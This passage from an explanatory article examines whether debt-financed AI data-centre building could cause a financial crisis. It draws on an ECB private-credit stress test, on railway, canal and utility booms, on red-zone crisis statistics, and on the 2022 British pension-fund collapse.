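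Cera and colleagues think that insurers and pension funds could cope with such a fall, because they invest for decades and few of their customers can withdraw money at short notice. Holders of some insurance policies would also bear part of the loss. But the averages may hide trouble at individual firms, because a few large institutions hold most of the private credit.

The test is a poor guide to a data-centre slump, because its heaviest defaults are at software companies, which suffer when AI succeeds. It also assumes that investment-grade bonds, those with at least fairly good credit ratings, keep their value. The hyperscalers' bonds and the Hyperion bonds are investment grade, and they would probably be among the first to lose value in such a slump. Most lenders to American data centres are also outside the euro area. Cera and colleagues warn that their conclusion could change if private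 credit became an important source of AI funding.

### Canals, railways and electricity

The BIS's historical comparisons suit AI in one respect, because investors in canals and railways also paid for expensive construction before anyone knew how much customers would use it. The damage to banks varied widely between these booms.

| Boom | Who paid | Who lost | What happened to banks |
|---|---|---|---|
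| American canals, 1830s | State governments, with money borrowed largely from Britain | Bondholders and taxpayers | Many failed, often because of land and cotton loans |
| British railways, 1840s | Shareholders, in instalments | Shareholders | Several failed in a short panic in 1847 |
| American railways, around 1870 | Mostly bondholders, with help from banks | Bondholders and banks | A major bank failed and a severe panic followed |
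| American electricity, 1920s | Investors in layers of indebted holding companies | Investors in the upper layers | Thousands failed in the Depression, mostly for other reasons |
| Telecoms, 1990s | Shareholders and bondholders | Shareholders and bondholders | No large American bank failed |

The canal boom shows that government backing does not guarantee repayment. New York's Erie Canal, which opened in 1825, earned so much in tolls that other states borrowed to build their own. Eight states and the territory of Florida had defaulted by 1842. Indiana and Michigan had handed bonds to the Morris Canal and Banking Company of New Jersey, which failed before it had paid for them all.

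Britain's railway mania was larger relative to the economy than today's AI boom. Parliament passed more than 250 railway acts in 1846, though companies never built about a third of the lines authorised during the mania. Construction spending peaked in 1847 at nearly 7 per cent of national income. Hepp's forecast implies that the five hyperscalers will spend about $760 billion in 2026, which is about 2.4 per cent of American GDP, and part of that spending goes abroad.

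The railways' shareholders usually paid in instalments. An investor might put down £5 for a £50 share and promise to pay the other £45 whenever the company called for it. A £5 rise in the share price doubled the investor's deposit, but if the company called for the money in a slump, the investor still had to pay the £45, however little the share was worth. These promises were not debts in the railway's accounts. They resemble the hyperscalers' commitments to pay for data centres they cannot use yet.

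Railway companies made heavy calls on their shareholders in 1846 and 1847, and many investors sold other shares to meet them. Railway shares lost roughly two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. Lenders were safer, because a railway could generally borrow only a third as much as its shareholders had put in. If a railway had £100 from shareholders and £33 from lenders, its assets had to lose three-quarters of their value before the lenders lost anything.

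The Royal Bank of Liverpool and several other banks failed in October 1847. Britain had paid for imported food with gold after a poor harvest in 1846, which made money scarce, and a collapse in grain prices in the summer of 1847 had ruined many merchants. The panic ended soon after the government promised to protect the Bank of England if it issued more notes than the law allowed. The railways' calls for cash probably made the shortage of money worse, but historians disagree about how much. The railway mania is therefore not a pure example of a contained loss, even though shareholders bore most of it.

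Later railway booms did more damage to finance. In the 1860s British contractors built lines in return for shares and bonds, then took out short-term loans against them. The London finance house Overend Gurney, which had lent heavily against such securities, failed in May 1866 and set off one of the worst panics of the century. In America, Jay Cooke's bank had lent large sums to the Northern Pacific Railway and could not sell enough of the railway's bonds. The bank failed in September 1873, and the New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days.

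All these booms built railways, but they differed in who held the debt and how soon the holders had to repay their own lenders. That supports judging AI more by its financing than by its technology, although the British and American economies of those years also differed in many other ways.

American electricity companies show how borrowing at several levels of ownership can magnify losses. Suppose a power company has assets of 100 and debts of 50. A holding company buys the 50 of equity, half of it with borrowed money, and a second holding company buys the first one's 25 of equity in the same way. The owners at the top have put in 12.5. If the power company's assets lose 10 per cent of their value, those owners lose 80 per cent of their investment, although no company had leverage above 2 before the loss.

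Samuel Insull's utility holding companies collapsed in 1932, but their power stations kept running. In all, 53 utility holding companies went into bankruptcy or receivership between 1929 and 1936.

Cera and colleagues point out that leverage also builds up along a chain in private credit, because the borrower, the fund and the fund's investors may each have debts. The effect is milder than it was for Insull's holding companies, which owned shares, because shares lose value before the loans that a credit fund owns. If a developer pays 30 per cent of a data centre's cost and a fund lends the rest, the centre must lose 30 per cent of its value before the fund loses anything.

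### How often credit booms end in a crisis

A larger set of cases can give some idea of the odds. In *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), Robin Greenwood, Samuel Hanson, Andrei Shleifer and Jakob Sørensen studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. They defined a "red zone" as a period when two things had happened over the previous three years:

- debt had grown relative to GDP by an amount in the top fifth of all their observations
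- asset prices had risen by an amount in the top third

They applied this test separately to companies, using company debt and share prices, and to households, using household debt and house prices. They took most of their crisis dates from Baron, Verner and Xiong, so their count includes banking crises without panics.

A country in the red zone for either company or household debt had about a 40 per cent chance of a financial crisis within three years. When neither debt nor prices had grown unusually fast, the chance was about 7 per cent. Crises were even more likely when companies and households were both in the red zone. These results suggest that crises are partly predictable and that booms in company debt can be dangerous, as mortgage booms can.

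Around six in ten red zones did not lead to a crisis within three years, and roughly a third of crises came without a red zone first. Acting on a red zone can still be worthwhile. A precaution that would certainly prevent a crisis is worth taking if the crisis would cost more than 2.5 times as much as the precaution (1 ÷ 0.4). If the precaution would only halve the chance of a crisis, from 40 to 20 per cent, the crisis must cost more than five times as much. Financial crises often cost several per cent of GDP, so this favours cheap measures such as collecting better data or asking banks to hold somewhat more capital.

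America probably meets only the share-price half of the definition. Share prices rose by more than 75 per cent in the three years to the end of 2025, far ahead of inflation. But company debt had been shrinking relative to GDP before AI borrowing rose sharply. The $1.1 trillion of public AI debt that the Federal Reserve counts is about 3.5 per cent of GDP. Even if companies had borrowed all of it within three years, the increase would probably be too small to reach the top fifth. Household debt has been falling relative to GDP.

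Counting off-balance-sheet commitments as company debt could change the result. If half of the $3 trillion in commitments were included, the total would rise by almost another 5 per cent of GDP, bringing America much closer to the red zone. But half is an arbitrary share, and some of the payments may never fall due.

The 40 per cent figure also describes national booms, so it doesn't measure the danger of seven companies doing so much of the borrowing, or of funds and insurers doing so much of the lending. An AI boom could stay outside the red zone because other companies are borrowing less, and still ruin the lenders that concentrated on AI.

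### What one crisis can prove

The 2008 mortgage collapse showed that losses can disable the financial system even when they are small relative to the world's wealth. One crisis is not enough to determine how often such losses do this, or which of the conditions in 2008 were necessary.

If each of six conditions is either present or absent, they can combine in 64 ways. The mortgage crisis shows what happened under one combination, with all six present. In AI financing in 2026, some of the conditions are strong, others are weak, and overnight funding is almost absent. The telecom bust and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank provide evidence about some other combinations, but most remain untested.

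Hindsight makes 2008 look like a better guide than it is. For *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory about a 34 per cent chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57 per cent. In a second experiment, knowing the outcome still swayed people when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Banks had run off-balance-sheet vehicles since the 1980s, mostly without trouble, but anyone who knows how 2008 ended is likely to see them as an obvious sign of disaster.

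Features that look alike can also work differently. The vehicles that held mortgage bonds in 2007 and the one that owns the Hyperion data center all kept debt out of a company's accounts. But the mortgage vehicles constantly needed new lenders, so a falling market could quickly close them, while the Hyperion vehicle can keep operating as long as Meta pays its rent.

High interest rates are an even weaker similarity to 2008. Patterson and Mallaby's *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* notes that yields on American government bonds were approaching levels last seen before 2008. But yields were higher still through most of the 1990s, and no comparable crisis followed. High yields matter if they make it harder for a particular borrower to refinance.

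The opposite mistake is to dismiss a danger because it looks unfamiliar. After 2008, regulators made banks hold more capital, and some lending moved to firms that those rules didn't cover. In *Bank Capital and the Growth of Private Credit* (2025), Sergey Chernenko, Robert Ialenti and David Scharfstein argue that the capital rules encourage banks to lend to credit funds instead of directly to companies.

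Suppose a bank must hold capital equal to 10 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, the total of its loans after each is adjusted for risk. A direct loan of 100 to a medium-sized company typically counts in full, so the bank needs capital of 10. If a fund makes the loan instead, using 50 from its own investors and 50 borrowed from the bank, the bank's 50 may count as only 10, so the bank would need capital of 1. The bank's loan to the fund is safer than a direct loan because the fund's investors would lose their 50 first. But the company now depends on a lender that cannot take insured deposits or routinely borrow from the central bank.

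European officials want more lending of this kind because they think banks supply too little money to risky young companies. Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the ECB, said on 16 November that Europe needed more market-based finance but also new rules to keep it stable, according to Morningstar's *ECB Urges Overhauls to Protect Financial System From AI, Government Debt* (2026).

A crisis among British pension funds in 2022 showed that financial trouble could move well outside the banks. Many of the funds had borrowed against government bonds, partly through repo, to match their assets to the pensions they would owe decades later. When the government announced large unfunded tax cuts that September, bond prices fell and lenders demanded more collateral. The funds sold bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England stopped the spiral by buying £19 billion of bonds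 in just over two weeks.

The bonds carried almost no risk of default, and the funds would not have to pay many of the pensions for decades. Pension funds are the sort of patient investor that Slok and the ECB expect to absorb AI losses, and most of them would. But long-term obligations don't protect a fund that has pledged its assets as collateral for short-term loans. The Bank of England could act within days because it already had a routine for buying government bonds, whereas no central bank has one for buying the bonds of a single data centre.
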